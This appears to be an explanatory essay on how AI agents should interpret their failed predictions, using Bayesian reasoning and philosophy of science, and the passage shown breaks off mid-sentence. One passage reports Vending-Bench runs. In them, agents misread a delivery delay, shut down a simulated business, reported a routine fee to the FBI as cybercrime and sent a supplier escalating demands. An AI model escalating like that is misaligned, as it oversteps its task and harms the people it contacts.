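# Should AI systems treat their own prediction failures as evidence against their world model?

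## What is a prediction failure, and what can it be evidence of?

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Many current agents pair a large language model, a neural network that reads and produces text, with a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do, and it needs these predictions to choose sensibly. *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), a paper on robots that write their own control programs, summarizes the idea as the question "after this action, what should the world look like?"

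Researchers apply the term "world model" to very different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. It adds that even a policy, the rule that selects an agent's next action based on what it has observed, can implicitly contain a model of the world. The broad sense is the useful one here, because an agent's expectations can be wrong whether they are in a separate model or implicit in its policy.

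A prediction failure occurs when an agent observes something that its world model ruled out or gave a low probability. The failure may mean that the model is wrong, but it may also mean that an unlikely event happened, an instrument gave a false reading, or the world changed after the agent learned about it.

### The missing parcel

A hypothetical agent buys parts for a small workshop. It expects parcels from its regular supplier within two days and assigns a probability of only 0.02 to a parcel still being missing on day five. On day five, the tracking tool shows no delivery.

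A standard framework for agents that cannot see everything, the partially observable Markov decision process, helps to lay out what might have gone wrong. As Zhu presents it, the world has a hidden state (where the parcel really is), a rule for how that state changes, a rule for what the agent observes in each state, and an environment that stays fixed during a task (this supplier, this carrier). The agent has only its history of observations and actions. To get the probability of the next observation, it multiplies three terms and sums over everything it is unsure of:

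p(observation | next state, environment) × p(next state | state, action, environment) × p(state, environment | history)

Any of these terms can be off. So can the assumptions behind all of them, for instance that the environment stays fixed.

| Culprit | In the parcel case | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | This is one of the 2 parcels in 100 that run late | Nothing |
| Faulty tracking tool | The parcel came, but the tool failed to record it | The agent's trust in the tool |
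| Mistaken belief about the current state | The payment bounced, so the order never went out | The agent's record of where the order stands |
| Wrong parameter | Late parcels were always more common than 2 in 100 | One number |
| Changed supplier | The supplier moved to a distant warehouse last week | Forecasts from last week onward |
| Wrong model structure | Delivery time depends on customs checks, for which the model has no variable | The form of the model |
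| Deliberate deception | The supplier kept the money and sent a false dispatch notice | The assumption that messages are honest |

The possible causes of a prediction failure overlap. A broken tracking tool produces a faulty observation, but it can also involve an error in the world model, because the agent relies on beliefs about the tool to predict what the tool will display. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which sets out criteria for evaluating language-model agents, counts what the tools do, and what the agent itself can do, as parts of the world model. An agent that blames the tool is therefore correcting its world model in this broad sense. It keeps its central belief, that the supplier delivers in two days, and gives up an auxiliary hypothesis, a background assumption needed to get from that belief to a prediction about the tracking page.

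Something close to this example happened in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which language models ran a vending machine business and ordered stock from wholesalers by email. Each confirmation gave an expected arrival date. The agents often assumed the goods were in storage by that morning, although the delivery could come later in the day. When they tried to restock the machine, they got an error.

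The cause was a mistaken belief about the current state. Waiting for the delivery email or checking the inventory again would have corrected it. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead announced a "complete system failure", declared the business closed, and reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and then sent the supplier daily demands for a refund, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after the agent noticed that an email about the delivery was dated later than its own attempt to restock.

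These early 2025 models have long since been replaced, and their behaviour should not be taken as typical of agents now. The confusion is still instructive because the accusation could sometimes be right. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor benchmark with adversarial suppliers and deliveries that arrive late or fail, and Futurism reports that even trusted suppliers can go out of business in it. An agent that always waited for the fulfilment email in that simulation would sometimes lose its money.

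### Weighing one explanation against another

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing probabilities in the light of evidence, has a form that suits this kind of problem:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities before the observation, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

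Suppose the purchasing agent starts with a probability of 0.99 that the supplier works as usual and 0.01 that it has switched to a slower service. The probability that a parcel is still missing on day five is 0.02 under the usual service and 0.5 under the slower one. The Bayes factor in favour of a switch is therefore 0.5 / 0.02 = 25, which raises the odds of a switch from 1:99 to 25:99 and its probability from 1 per cent to about 20. The failure is evidence against the old belief, but the old belief is still more likely to be true. If a second parcel fails in the same way, independently of the first, the odds rise to 625:99 and the probability of a switch to about 86 per cent.

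A broken tracking tool would explain the blank page even better, because it would produce one with probability 1. But that makes the blank page only twice as likely as it would be under a slower service, a Bayes factor of 2, so a single missing parcel does little to separate the two explanations. Which one the agent considers likelier will depend almost entirely on how often it thinks tools break and suppliers change.

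### Why low probability is not enough

Surprisal measures how improbable an observation was for the agent. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to the observation, in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with probability 0.5 has 1 bit of surprisal, and an event with probability 0.02, like the missing parcel under the usual service, has 5.6 bits.

An outcome can have high surprisal even when the model is correct, so high surprisal alone is not evidence against the model. Any exact sequence of 20 fair coin flips has probability 1 in 1,048,576, or 20 bits of surprisal, so anyone who flips a fair coin 20 times is certain to see a 20-bit event. If that much surprisal refuted fairness, 20 flips would be enough to reject every coin as unfair, including the fair ones.

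A sequence of outcomes is evidence against a hypothesis if a rival hypothesis predicts it better. Suppose we flip a coin 20 times to test whether it is fair or lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Every particular sequence has a surprisal of 20 bits under the fair-coin hypothesis, but the evidence depends on the sequence. A particular sequence with 11 heads and 9 tails is about 2.5 times as probable if the coin is fair, so it is mild evidence for fairness. One with 16 heads and 4 tails is about 28 times as probable if the coin is biased, so it is evidence for bias.

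After seeing any sequence of 20 coin tosses, one can invent the hypothesis that the coin was rigged to produce exactly that sequence, which gives the data probability 1. But there are 1,048,576 such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence. An agent with no earlier reason to favor one of them has to divide its prior probability among them all, and the tiny share each receives cancels the huge Bayes factor.

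Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, make the same point about detecting change. To judge whether the environment has changed, an observer needs to know how much more expected an observation would have been after a change, not just how unexpected it was. Measured in bits, the evidence is the difference between two surprisals. The missing parcel has a surprisal of 5.6 bits under the usual service and 1 bit under the slower one, and the difference of 4.6 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor of 25.

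### Surprise as a change of belief

Surprisal describes the observation, while Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changed the agent's beliefs. Modirshanechi and colleagues define Bayesian surprise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the logarithm of the ratio of prior to posterior, then summing over all hypotheses.

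The agent that started with 0.99 and 0.01 gave the missing parcel an overall probability of 0.0248, so its surprisal was 5.3 bits. Its shift to roughly 0.80 and 0.20 amounts to only 0.26 bits of Bayesian surprise. A more dogmatic agent that considers only the usual service has a higher surprisal, 5.6 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is exactly zero because it has no other hypothesis to shift belief to. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi (2009) define surprise so that only data that substantially change an observer's beliefs count as surprising, however rare the data are.

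High surprisal with almost no Bayesian surprise is thus ambiguous. It occurs when an agent has a good model and a rare event happens by chance, but also when the agent lacks the right hypothesis.

### Updating and model revision

The dogmatic agent's trouble illustrates the difference between updating and model revision. Updating shifts probability among hypotheses the agent already considers, while model revision adds, replaces or restructures hypotheses.

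Updating includes filtering and some forms of system identification. Engineers use filtering when they know how a system works but cannot see its state. Zhu describes it as repeatedly predicting where the state will move, then correcting the prediction with the new observation by Bayes' rule. An agent would track a parcel this way from a few depot scans. When engineers don't know how the system works, they use system identification to estimate its workings from recorded behaviour. This is also updating if the form of the model is fixed and only its parameters are unknown.

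Suspecting that the world has changed can also be part of updating, provided the agent allowed for change in advance. In the set-up that Modirshanechi and colleagues analyse, the environment may change abruptly at each step with probability p. The exact Bayesian response to a new observation is then a weighted average of two beliefs, one that adds the observation to everything learned so far and one that starts again from the original prior. The weight on starting again is mS / (1 + mS), where S is the Bayes factor for a change and m is p / (1 − p). With p = 0.01 and S = 25 the weight is 0.20, which matches the purchasing agent's new probability that its supplier has switched.

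If the agent's model has no place for customs checks, their prior probability is effectively zero, and no Bayes factor can raise odds of zero. This is a case of misspecification, in which none of the hypotheses the agent considers is true. Bayes' rule will only redistribute belief among the wrong hypotheses. The agent has to add customs checks to its model by some other means, which dep
 on how the model is built.

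### Where a world model sits

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts world models for language-model agents by what computes the step from one state to the next. This can be the language model itself, after extra training or with a suitable prompt, or a program that the language model has written. Robotics and game-playing also use an older approach, purpose-built learned simulators.

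*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes the basic design of such a simulator. One network compresses each observation into a compact code, another predicts the next code, and a small controller learns to act inside the predictions. DayDreamer, a later system in this line, kept learning while running on a real robot. These systems revise their models through more training, which usually adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the recorded outcomes, or equivalently to lower average surprisal. This procedure has no separate step for finding the cause of a failed prediction, so it would treat a false reading from a tracking tool like any other data.

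A world model written as a program is easier to take apart. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent play small, unfamiliar computer games by writing Python code that predicts the next screen. The harness compares the predicted and actual screens after each move and halts the plan at the first difference. The agent is told to treat any mismatch as a modelling error and fix it before going on. It is also told to run a verifier after each edit, which checks the code against all earlier observations, and is prompted separately to replace special cases with general rules. Such revisions can change the model's structure. For example, an agent could add a customs variable in a few lines.

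Under Rodionov's instruction, the agent always blames its world model for a failed prediction. That is reasonable when the screen accurately shows the state of the game. But a purchasing agent with the same instruction would revise its model of the supplier every time a courier forgot to scan a barcode, even if the delivery had arrived as predicted. *Predictive Code Worlds* allows a more precise diagnosis, because its programs separate reading the scene from predicting what an action will change, and a failed attempt returns the specific fact that differed from the prediction.

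World models can also take the form of notes. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system in which a language model predicts the result of each action. When the prediction and result differ, another language model call writes a general rule for later prompts. Each rule starts with an evidence score of 1. The score rises when later observations support the rule and falls when they contradict it, and the prompt excludes any rule whose score drops to zero or below. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, never change. Zhang and colleagues leave them alone because retraining a large model after every mismatch costs too much and can damage knowledge that was fine before. A note such as "this supplier now takes a week" is easy to add or delete, but it helps only if the language model uses it.

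Then there is whatever the weights already hold. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a predictive model of its environment encoded in its policy, even if nobody built one in. Their proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules do not change, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The original theorem puts a limit on how wrong the encoded model can be. If the true probability of a transition is P, and the agent achieves goals with up to n successive sub-goals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most

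√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the model's probability for an even-odds transition must be within about 0.075 of the true value. For a transition with probability 0.02, such as a parcel arriving very late, the permitted error is about 0.021, slightly more than the probability itself. A highly competent agent could therefore have a model in which parcels are never very late. Prediction failures come from rare events, which are also the events that competence least guarantees an agent has learned.

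A working purchasing agent would probably have several of these, such as general knowledge of shipping in its weights, notes on each supplier in its prompt, and perhaps a short script that forecasts stock. Correcting one doesn't change the others. For example, the agent can write down that deliveries now take a week while its script keeps reordering as if they took two days.

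## When is it reasonable to explain a surprise away?

When a parcel is missing, the purchasing agent can always keep its belief that the supplier is fast by blaming the tracking tool, the courier or the weather. Some excuses of this kind are true. In 2011 a physics experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists who blamed the equipment rather than the theory of relativity were right. Faulty detectors had produced the result, as Gershman (2018) notes in *How to never be wrong*, a review of how people and scientists protect their beliefs.

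### The Duhem–Quine problem

The agent's central belief, H, is that the supplier is fast, and its auxiliary hypothesis, A, is that the tracker is accurate. Together they imply that the tracker will show a delivery by day five. If it shows none by then, the agent can deduce that at least one of H and A is false, but not which.

Most predictions depend on many more assumptions than this. An astronomer cannot work out where a planet will appear tonight from Newton's laws alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, the calculation also needs the positions, masses and velocities of the bodies involved, and any of these could be wrong.

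The physicist Pierre Duhem described the problem in the early twentieth century. When a result contradicts a prediction, a physicist learns that at least one of the hypotheses behind the prediction is unacceptable, "but the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, including mathematics and logic. Philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

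It can be hard to tell when a surprise should be explained away. Gershman recounts two cases in which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier defended Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, correctly for Uranus and wrongly for Mercury. Uranus did not move as the theory predicted, and in 1845 Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that an unseen planet could be pulling it off course. Observers found the planet, Neptune, a year later. Mercury's orbit also deviated from the predictions, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it did not exist. Mercury's orbit was evidence against Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for it.

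### Lakatos on good and bad rescues

Karl Popper held that scientists should specify in advance which observations would refute their theory. Imre Lakatos thought that this ignored how good scientists behave. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he argued that every theory has unsolved anomalies throughout its life. When Newton's theory was published, it could not properly explain the moon's motion. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones as the earth goes round the sun, but for nearly three centuries, until 1838, astronomers had no instruments good enough to detect the shift.

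Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each of which is a series of theories with the same central claims, called its "hard core". Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which researchers adjust when a prediction fails. They follow a rule Lakatos called the negative heuristic, which is to leave the core alone. The positive heuristic is a set of hints about what to change instead, such as looking for another planet when an orbit looks wrong.

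On its own, this would permit endless excuses, but Lakatos also distinguished progressive programmes from degenerating ones. In a progressive programme, each new version of the theory predicts unexpected facts, and at least some of these predictions come true. The discovery of Neptune fits this description because observers used the calculations to decide where to look. In a degenerating programme, researchers change their assumptions only to accommodate facts they already know. Lakatos's main example was Marxism, whose defenders explained away each failed prediction but, in his view, never correctly predicted anything surprising.

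The purchasing agent can apply the same test. If its tracker is broken, parcels that have arrived from other suppliers should also be missing from the tracking page. If the agent checks and finds that they are, the excuse has correctly predicted something new. "The driver must have had a bad day" explains one missing parcel but predicts nothing else the agent could check.

But Lakatos's test sets no deadline. Lakatos said that it does not offer "instant rationality", that a young programme may need decades before it succeeds, and that it is not dishonest to keep working on a degenerating one. A physicist may be able to wait, but an agent that has to decide by Friday whether to order from someone else needs to know how much to lower its confidence now.

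### Dividing the blame

Bayes' rule can give the agent a number. It spreads the blame over H and A according to how probable each combination of them was beforehand and how well that combination predicts the failure. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argued that the standard version of this solution begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution, and proposed a different one. As Gershman presents it, Strevens's version assumes that the failure affects belief in H only by ruling out the combination of H and A. It follows that

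P(H | failure) = P(H) × (1 − P(A | H)) / (1 − P(A | H) × P(H))

where P(A | H) is the probability that the tracker is accurate if the supplier is fast.

Suppose the agent gives H a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the page shows a delivery by day five only if both are true. This is stricter than the earlier example, where even a fast supplier's parcels were occasionally late. H and A can each be true or false, which gives four combinations.

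| Combination | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fast supplier, accurate tracker | 0.54 | 0 |
| Fast supplier, faulty tracker | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Slow supplier, accurate tracker | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Slow supplier, faulty tracker | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The failure eliminates the top row. The other three rows had a total probability of 0.46, so the agent divides each by 0.46 to make them add up to 1. Its confidence in the supplier falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and its confidence in the tracker falls from 0.6 to 0.13.

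The agent mostly blames the tracker because it trusted the tracker less to begin with. If it had given the tracker a probability of 0.95, the same failure would have cut its confidence in the supplier to 0.31 and in the tracker to 0.66. Bayes' rule has no special treatment for central beliefs. According to Gershman, they usually survive because they tend to have more evidence behind them than the auxiliaries do. An agent can therefore keep a belief despite contrary evidence without wishful thinking.

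An excuse also protects H better when it makes the failure more likely. In the table, a faulty tracker never shows a delivery. If it missed only half of them, one blank page would lower H to 0.64 instead of 0.78. Gershman points out that strong resistance to evidence requires excuses that make the failure nearly certain.

### When failures continue

Suppose three parcels in a row fail to appear, and the agent needs a separate explanation for each, such as a server fault, then a mistyped order number, then a damaged barcode. If these explanations are independent and each has a probability of 0.4, a fast supplier would produce each blank page with probability 0.4 and a slow one with probability 1. Each failure then multiplies the odds of H by 0.4, so three failures reduce them from 9:1 to 0.576:1. The table compares this with a single lasting fault in the tracker.

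| Failures so far | H, if each needs a new excuse | H, if one fault hides every delivery | H, if one fault hides half the deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

By the third failed prediction, an agent that has treated each failure as an isolated accident should believe that the supplier is probably slow. This is the Bayesian version of Lakatos's complaint about research programmes that keep needing repairs.

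If one fault hides every delivery, H stays at 0.78 however many parcels go missing. That value is correct, but it shouldn't reassure the agent, because the supplier could be terrible without the agent finding out. The tracker would show the same blank page whether the supplier was fast or slow, so after the first failure the agent learns nothing more about the supplier from it.

The agent's best move is to check the tracker separately, for example by looking up a parcel it knows has arrived. Under the assumptions of the example, if the tracker is accurate, H is false and its probability drops to 0. If the tracker is faulty, the blank page was no evidence about the supplier, and the probability of H returns to 0.9. The figure of 0.78 is the average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is, and the check can show which one applies.

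### What makes an excuse sound

An excuse should have been reasonably probable before the agent needed it. The agent could estimate the chance of a tracker fault from last year's records, without looking at the missing parcel. It's much easier to invent an excuse that fits the failure perfectly, like the earlier example of a coin rigged to produce one exact sequence, but such an excuse usually has a tiny prior probability. Philosophers often call these excuses "ad hoc", which for Gershman just means that they have a low prior probability and make the observation very likely. The Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc in this sense, but it was still worth pursuing because a telescope could show whether the planet was there.

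Gershman also describes a 1920s dispute in atomic physics that was settled by separate testing. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen, which indicated that bombarded atoms were emitting charged particles. Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen when no particles could be emitted, and they reported flashes at about the same rate. This gave Rutherford's side good reason to blame the conflicting result on the observers.

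Some philosophers think that tests like Chadwick's are what identify the faulty hypothesis, and that Bayes' rule adds little. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that the Bayesian approach fails to settle which hypothesis is at fault, and that scientists often do settle it by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately with statistical methods that control errors. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a version of Popper's approach on the similar ground that scientists can also measure how well an auxiliary hypothesis has stood up to tests. The criticism has some force, because the result of 0.78 is only as good as the 0.9 and 0.6 that went into it. An agent that made those numbers up will get a precise but poorly supported answer. But the Bayesian calculation shows how much a separate test could change the result, and it still gives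 an answer when no test is possible.

Separate tests matter most for sweeping excuses. Under the calculation above, an agent that invents a new excuse for every failure will lose confidence, but it can avoid this by adopting one excuse that covers everything. Gershman notes that the tobacco industry tried to undermine faith in the science of smoking as a whole, which is more powerful than disputing a single study. Someone who accepts that the whole field is corrupt can dismiss every later study without a new excuse, just as one permanent tracker fault explains any number of missing parcels. A language model that decided that any document contradicting it must be fake could dismiss evidence in the same way. Counting excuses won't reveal the mistake, so the agent needs evidence about the source from elsewhere.

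### How people explain surprises

People often invent auxiliary hypotheses. *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) repeated and extended a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the new study, 121 people recruited online each received three short reports, one each about a personality, a social situation and a physical situation, with a warning that the source of each report was of uncertain validity.

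The personality report described Tom W., a tidy, self-centred high-school student with little sympathy for others. Participants ranked nine graduate fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each one. They then learned that Tom was training to teach disabled children, and had to outline a theory connecting the report to this outcome. The researchers sorted the answers by whether people blamed the report, added new facts or links to reconcile it with the outcome, or failed to reconcile the two.

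| Type of report | Blamed the report | Added an auxiliary hypothesis | Failed to reconcile them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 8% | 75% | 7% |
| Social | 42% | 47% | 12% |
| Physical | 60% | 35% | 5% |

One participant suggested that Tom had had a hard childhood and wanted to help other children. Another explained a conflict in the social story by proposing a secret affair between the chief executive and a colleague. Across all three reports, participants blamed the report in 37 per cent of their answers and added an auxiliary hypothesis in 52 per cent.

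In a follow-up, Papakonstantinou and colleagues gave 29 people pairs of conflicting accounts and varied the sources' credibility. For example, an anonymous blog post might accuse a politician of corruption before a respected news outlet refuted the claim in detail. Participants could easily have dismissed the weaker source, but they still invented auxiliary hypotheses in 27 per cent of cases. The figure was 38 per cent when a strong source followed a weak one. The researchers found no clear effect of credibility, although the sample was too small to rule one out.

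These experiments show that people readily invent explanations, but not that they are wrong to do so. The experimenters asked for a theory connecting the report to the outcome, which invites people to make one up. A difficult childhood could also lead an unsympathetic teenager into teaching. Still, the participants had been told that the personality tests might not be valid, and it is hard to see why only 8 per cent used that as an explanation.

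A gambling experiment by Dorfman and colleagues (2018), which Gershman describes, comes closer to testing whether people divide blame sensibly. Participants chose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. In one condition, a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold. In another, a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. A Bayesian should learn less from rocks in the bandit condition, because the bandit may have put them there. Participants did learn less from bad outcomes with the bandit than with the tycoon. They also showed an optimistic bias, learning more overall from good outcomes than bad ones.

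### Noticing confusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, is much more suspicious of explanations that come easily. The 2007 essay *Your Strength as a Rationalist* recalls a story from an online chatroom about a man with chest pains whom an ambulance crew had examined and left at home. Yudkowsky believed that crews always take such patients to hospital, and reconciled the story with this belief through a slightly forced explanation, that the paramedics must have known the pains were harmless. The man turned out to have invented the story.

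Yudkowsky's lesson was to notice confusion and treat it as a sign that either the model or the story is false. The model may be right, as it was in the chatroom, where his original belief about ambulances was correct and the story was false. His forced explanation did harm because it let him keep believing both, so he had no reason to look more closely at either.

Yudkowsky also argues that someone who can explain every outcome equally well has no knowledge. The parcel example shows why. Before looking at the page, the agent expects a delivery to appear with probability 0.54, which would raise the probability of H to 1, and a blank page with probability 0.46, which would lower it to 0.78. The weighted average is 0.9, the probability the agent started with. If the agent decided in advance that a blank page would not lower the probability of H, it could not count a delivery as evidence for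 H either.

An agent doesn't have to reject every explanation it thinks of after a surprise. Astronomers proposed Neptune to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and later observed the planet. But the agent should keep the failure on record as unexplained until it has evidence for the explanation besides the failure itself.

### Mandelbaum's objection

Gershman argues that people's stubbornness may be rational, but Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, argues that human belief change does not even approximate Bayes' rule. In one series of experiments Mandelbaum discusses, people with no previous opinion formed a theory about whether good firefighters take more risks or fewer, then stuck to it when they saw contrary evidence. A strong prior belief can hardly explain this, because they had only just acquired the belief.

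Mandelbaum's main evidence is a 1975 experiment by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson. Participants read an invented article reporting that scholars had found letters in which New Testament writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God. Christians who accepted the article as true came to believe more strongly that Jesus was the Son of God, while those who rejected it did not change their belief. Mandelbaum argues that no choice of prior probabilities could make this response Bayesian. He proposes that people have a "psychological immune system", in which evidence against a belief that is part of their identity causes discomfort, and they reaffirm the belief to relieve that discomfort.

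A reviewer suggested a Bayesian explanation in which believers think people would try to fool them about God only if God existed. Mandelbaum replies that this could explain believers who rejected the article, but the ones whose belief grew had accepted it. That is a good answer if they accepted it in full, because under Bayes' rule people should not become more confident in a belief when they see evidence they think is less likely if the belief is true than if it is false. But saying an article is true is a fairly weak sign of accepting what it implies, and people may also overstate their faith after reading an attack on it.

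Bayesian reasoning better explains a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and both became more extreme. Jern and colleagues (2014) showed that Bayesian reasoners could become more extreme in this way if they suspected researchers of bias. A supporter who reads a study against the death penalty might become surer that researchers are biased, and therefore surer that the penalty works. Mandelbaum finds the required assumptions implausible because one is that people believe most others disagree with them, while people usually overestimate how many others agree.

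Gershman claims only that resistance to evidence does not by itself prove irrationality, and leaves open whether people are rational in this way. Mandelbaum argues against Bayes' rule as a description of human minds. Even if Mandelbaum is right, that gives the purchasing agent no reason to calculate differently.

Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, defend a position similar to Gershman's in the harder case of conspiracy theories. They argue that a believer can protect a central belief by revising auxiliary ones without breaking any rule of Bayesian updating. If such a believer is irrational, they suggest, it is because the beliefs never settle into a stable network that the evidence supports well. A purchasing agent could fail in the same way by blaming its wrong delivery predictions on the tracker one week, the courier the next and the weather after that. Each explanation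 might be reasonable at the time, but after a year the agent still couldn't predict when its parcels will arrive.

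## Why can Bayesian updating miss that every hypothesis is wrong?

In the parcel calculations so far, the agent's hypotheses always included the truth. The supplier was fast or slow, and the tracker was accurate or faulty. Bayes' rule is much less helpful when none of the hypotheses is true. Their probabilities must still add up to 1, so whenever one loses probability the others gain it, even if they all fit the data badly.

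### A confident winner

Suppose the agent has a new supplier and considers only two hypotheses, that 20 per cent of its parcels arrive late or that 40 per cent do. It starts with even odds. The true rate is 70 per cent, and 70 of the first 100 parcels are late. Each late parcel doubles the odds in favour of 40 per cent (0.4 / 0.2), and each punctual one multiplies them by 0.75 (0.6 / 0.8). The final odds are

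2^70 × 0.75^30 ≈ 2 × 10^17 to 1

The agent is now practically certain that the rate is 40 per cent. But a supplier with that rate would deliver about 40 of every 100 parcels late, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 70 is about six standard deviations above that. The chance of 70 or more is roughly 1 in 800 million.

The posterior doesn't show that both hypotheses are wrong, because it depends only on how they compare with each other. It can even be more extreme when both are wrong than when one is right. If exactly 40 parcels had been late, as the 40 per cent hypothesis predicts, the odds in its favour would have been only about 35,000 to 1.

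### Where the probability goes

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to the posterior under misspecification. As data accumulate, it concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the measure behind Bayesian surprise, but here it compares a hypothesis with the true process:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

Here q(y) is the true probability of outcome y, p(y) is the probability the hypothesis gives it, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. The result is the average extra surprisal per observation from using the hypothesis instead of the truth. When the true rate is 70 per cent, the extra surprisal is 0.27 bits per parcel for the 40 per cent hypothesis and 0.84 bits for the 20 per cent one. The difference, 0.575 bits before rounding, adds up to 57.5 bits over 100 parcels, and 2^57.5 is the 2 × 10^17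 above.

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general form. After n observations, the posterior probability of a hypothesis θ is roughly proportional to

p(θ) × exp( −n × (D(θ) − D_min) )

where D(θ) is its divergence from the truth in natural-log units and D_min is the smallest divergence on the list. Every hypothesis except the closest therefore loses probability exponentially. The result needs some technical conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples in which it is not enough for the closest hypothesis to be covered by the prior.

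The hypothesis that Bayesian updating favours may not be the closest one in percentage points. Suppose the two hypotheses were that 40 per cent and 95 per cent of parcels arrive late, and 70 parcels in 100 were late. The 95 per cent hypothesis is nearer to 70, but the agent would favour 40 per cent by about 1.2 million to 1, because the 95 per cent hypothesis gave each of the 30 punctual parcels a probability of only 0.05.

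There may also be no single closest hypothesis. Suppose the true rate of late parcels is 50 per cent and the agent considers only 40 and 60 per cent. The odds of 60 per cent against 40 per cent are 1.5 raised to the number of late parcels minus the number of punctual ones. After 1,000 parcels the two counts typically differ by about 25, so the agent favours one hypothesis by about 25,000 to 1. Later it may become just as sure of the other. Gelman and Shalizi note that the posterior can go back and forth like this forever.

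*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose actions affect the data they get, and finds that the closest model then depends on how often they take each action. For example, if small parcels arrive on time more often than large ones, but an agent assumes one on-time rate for both, the rate it settles on will depend on what share of its orders are small.

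### A case in which more data did not help

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a simple problem in which Bayesian updating with a misspecified model did not find the best available hypothesis, although Berk's result suggests that it would.

In the experiment, a fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, x was drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y was random noise averaging zero. On tails, x and y were both exactly zero. The best prediction of y was therefore always zero. In one version, the hypotheses were polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, which all falsely assumed that the noise had the same size everywhere, when half the points had no noise at all. But the hypotheses did include the flat line at zero, which was the closest in Berk's sense and also gave the best predictions of y.

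Given 100 points, the posterior favoured curves that wiggled to follow the noise, and predicted new points badly. As the sample grew, it moved towards more and more complex models. Half of the data lay exactly on the correct line, but those points caused the failure. When the researchers trained the same method only on the noisy points, for which the model was correct, it did very well.

A blend of many curves can have lower surprisal than any single curve on the list. Bayes' rule favors low surprisal, so it kept the blend, even though the blend was worse at predicting the average value of y. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the closest hypothesis require stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is correct.

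Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, makes the agent learn more slowly. It raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

An η of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and an η of 0 means the agent never learns. SafeBayes chooses η by testing how well different values predict each data point from the points before it. In the polynomial example, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly any worse than ordinary Bayes. The researchers caution that they constructed the data to show what can go wrong, and that how often this happens with real data is still unknown.

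Lowering the learning rate does not add a missing hypothesis. With η = 0.4, the agent that considers only two late-delivery rates would still favour 40 per cent over the other rate by about 8.5 million to 1.

### Checking the whole list

Bayesian updating lacks a step called model criticism, in which the agent checks whether its model could plausibly have produced the data. The agent does this with a predictive check, simulating data from the model and comparing them with the real data.

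George Box proposed in 1980 to simulate from the model as it stood before the data arrived. This prior predictive check uses the distribution

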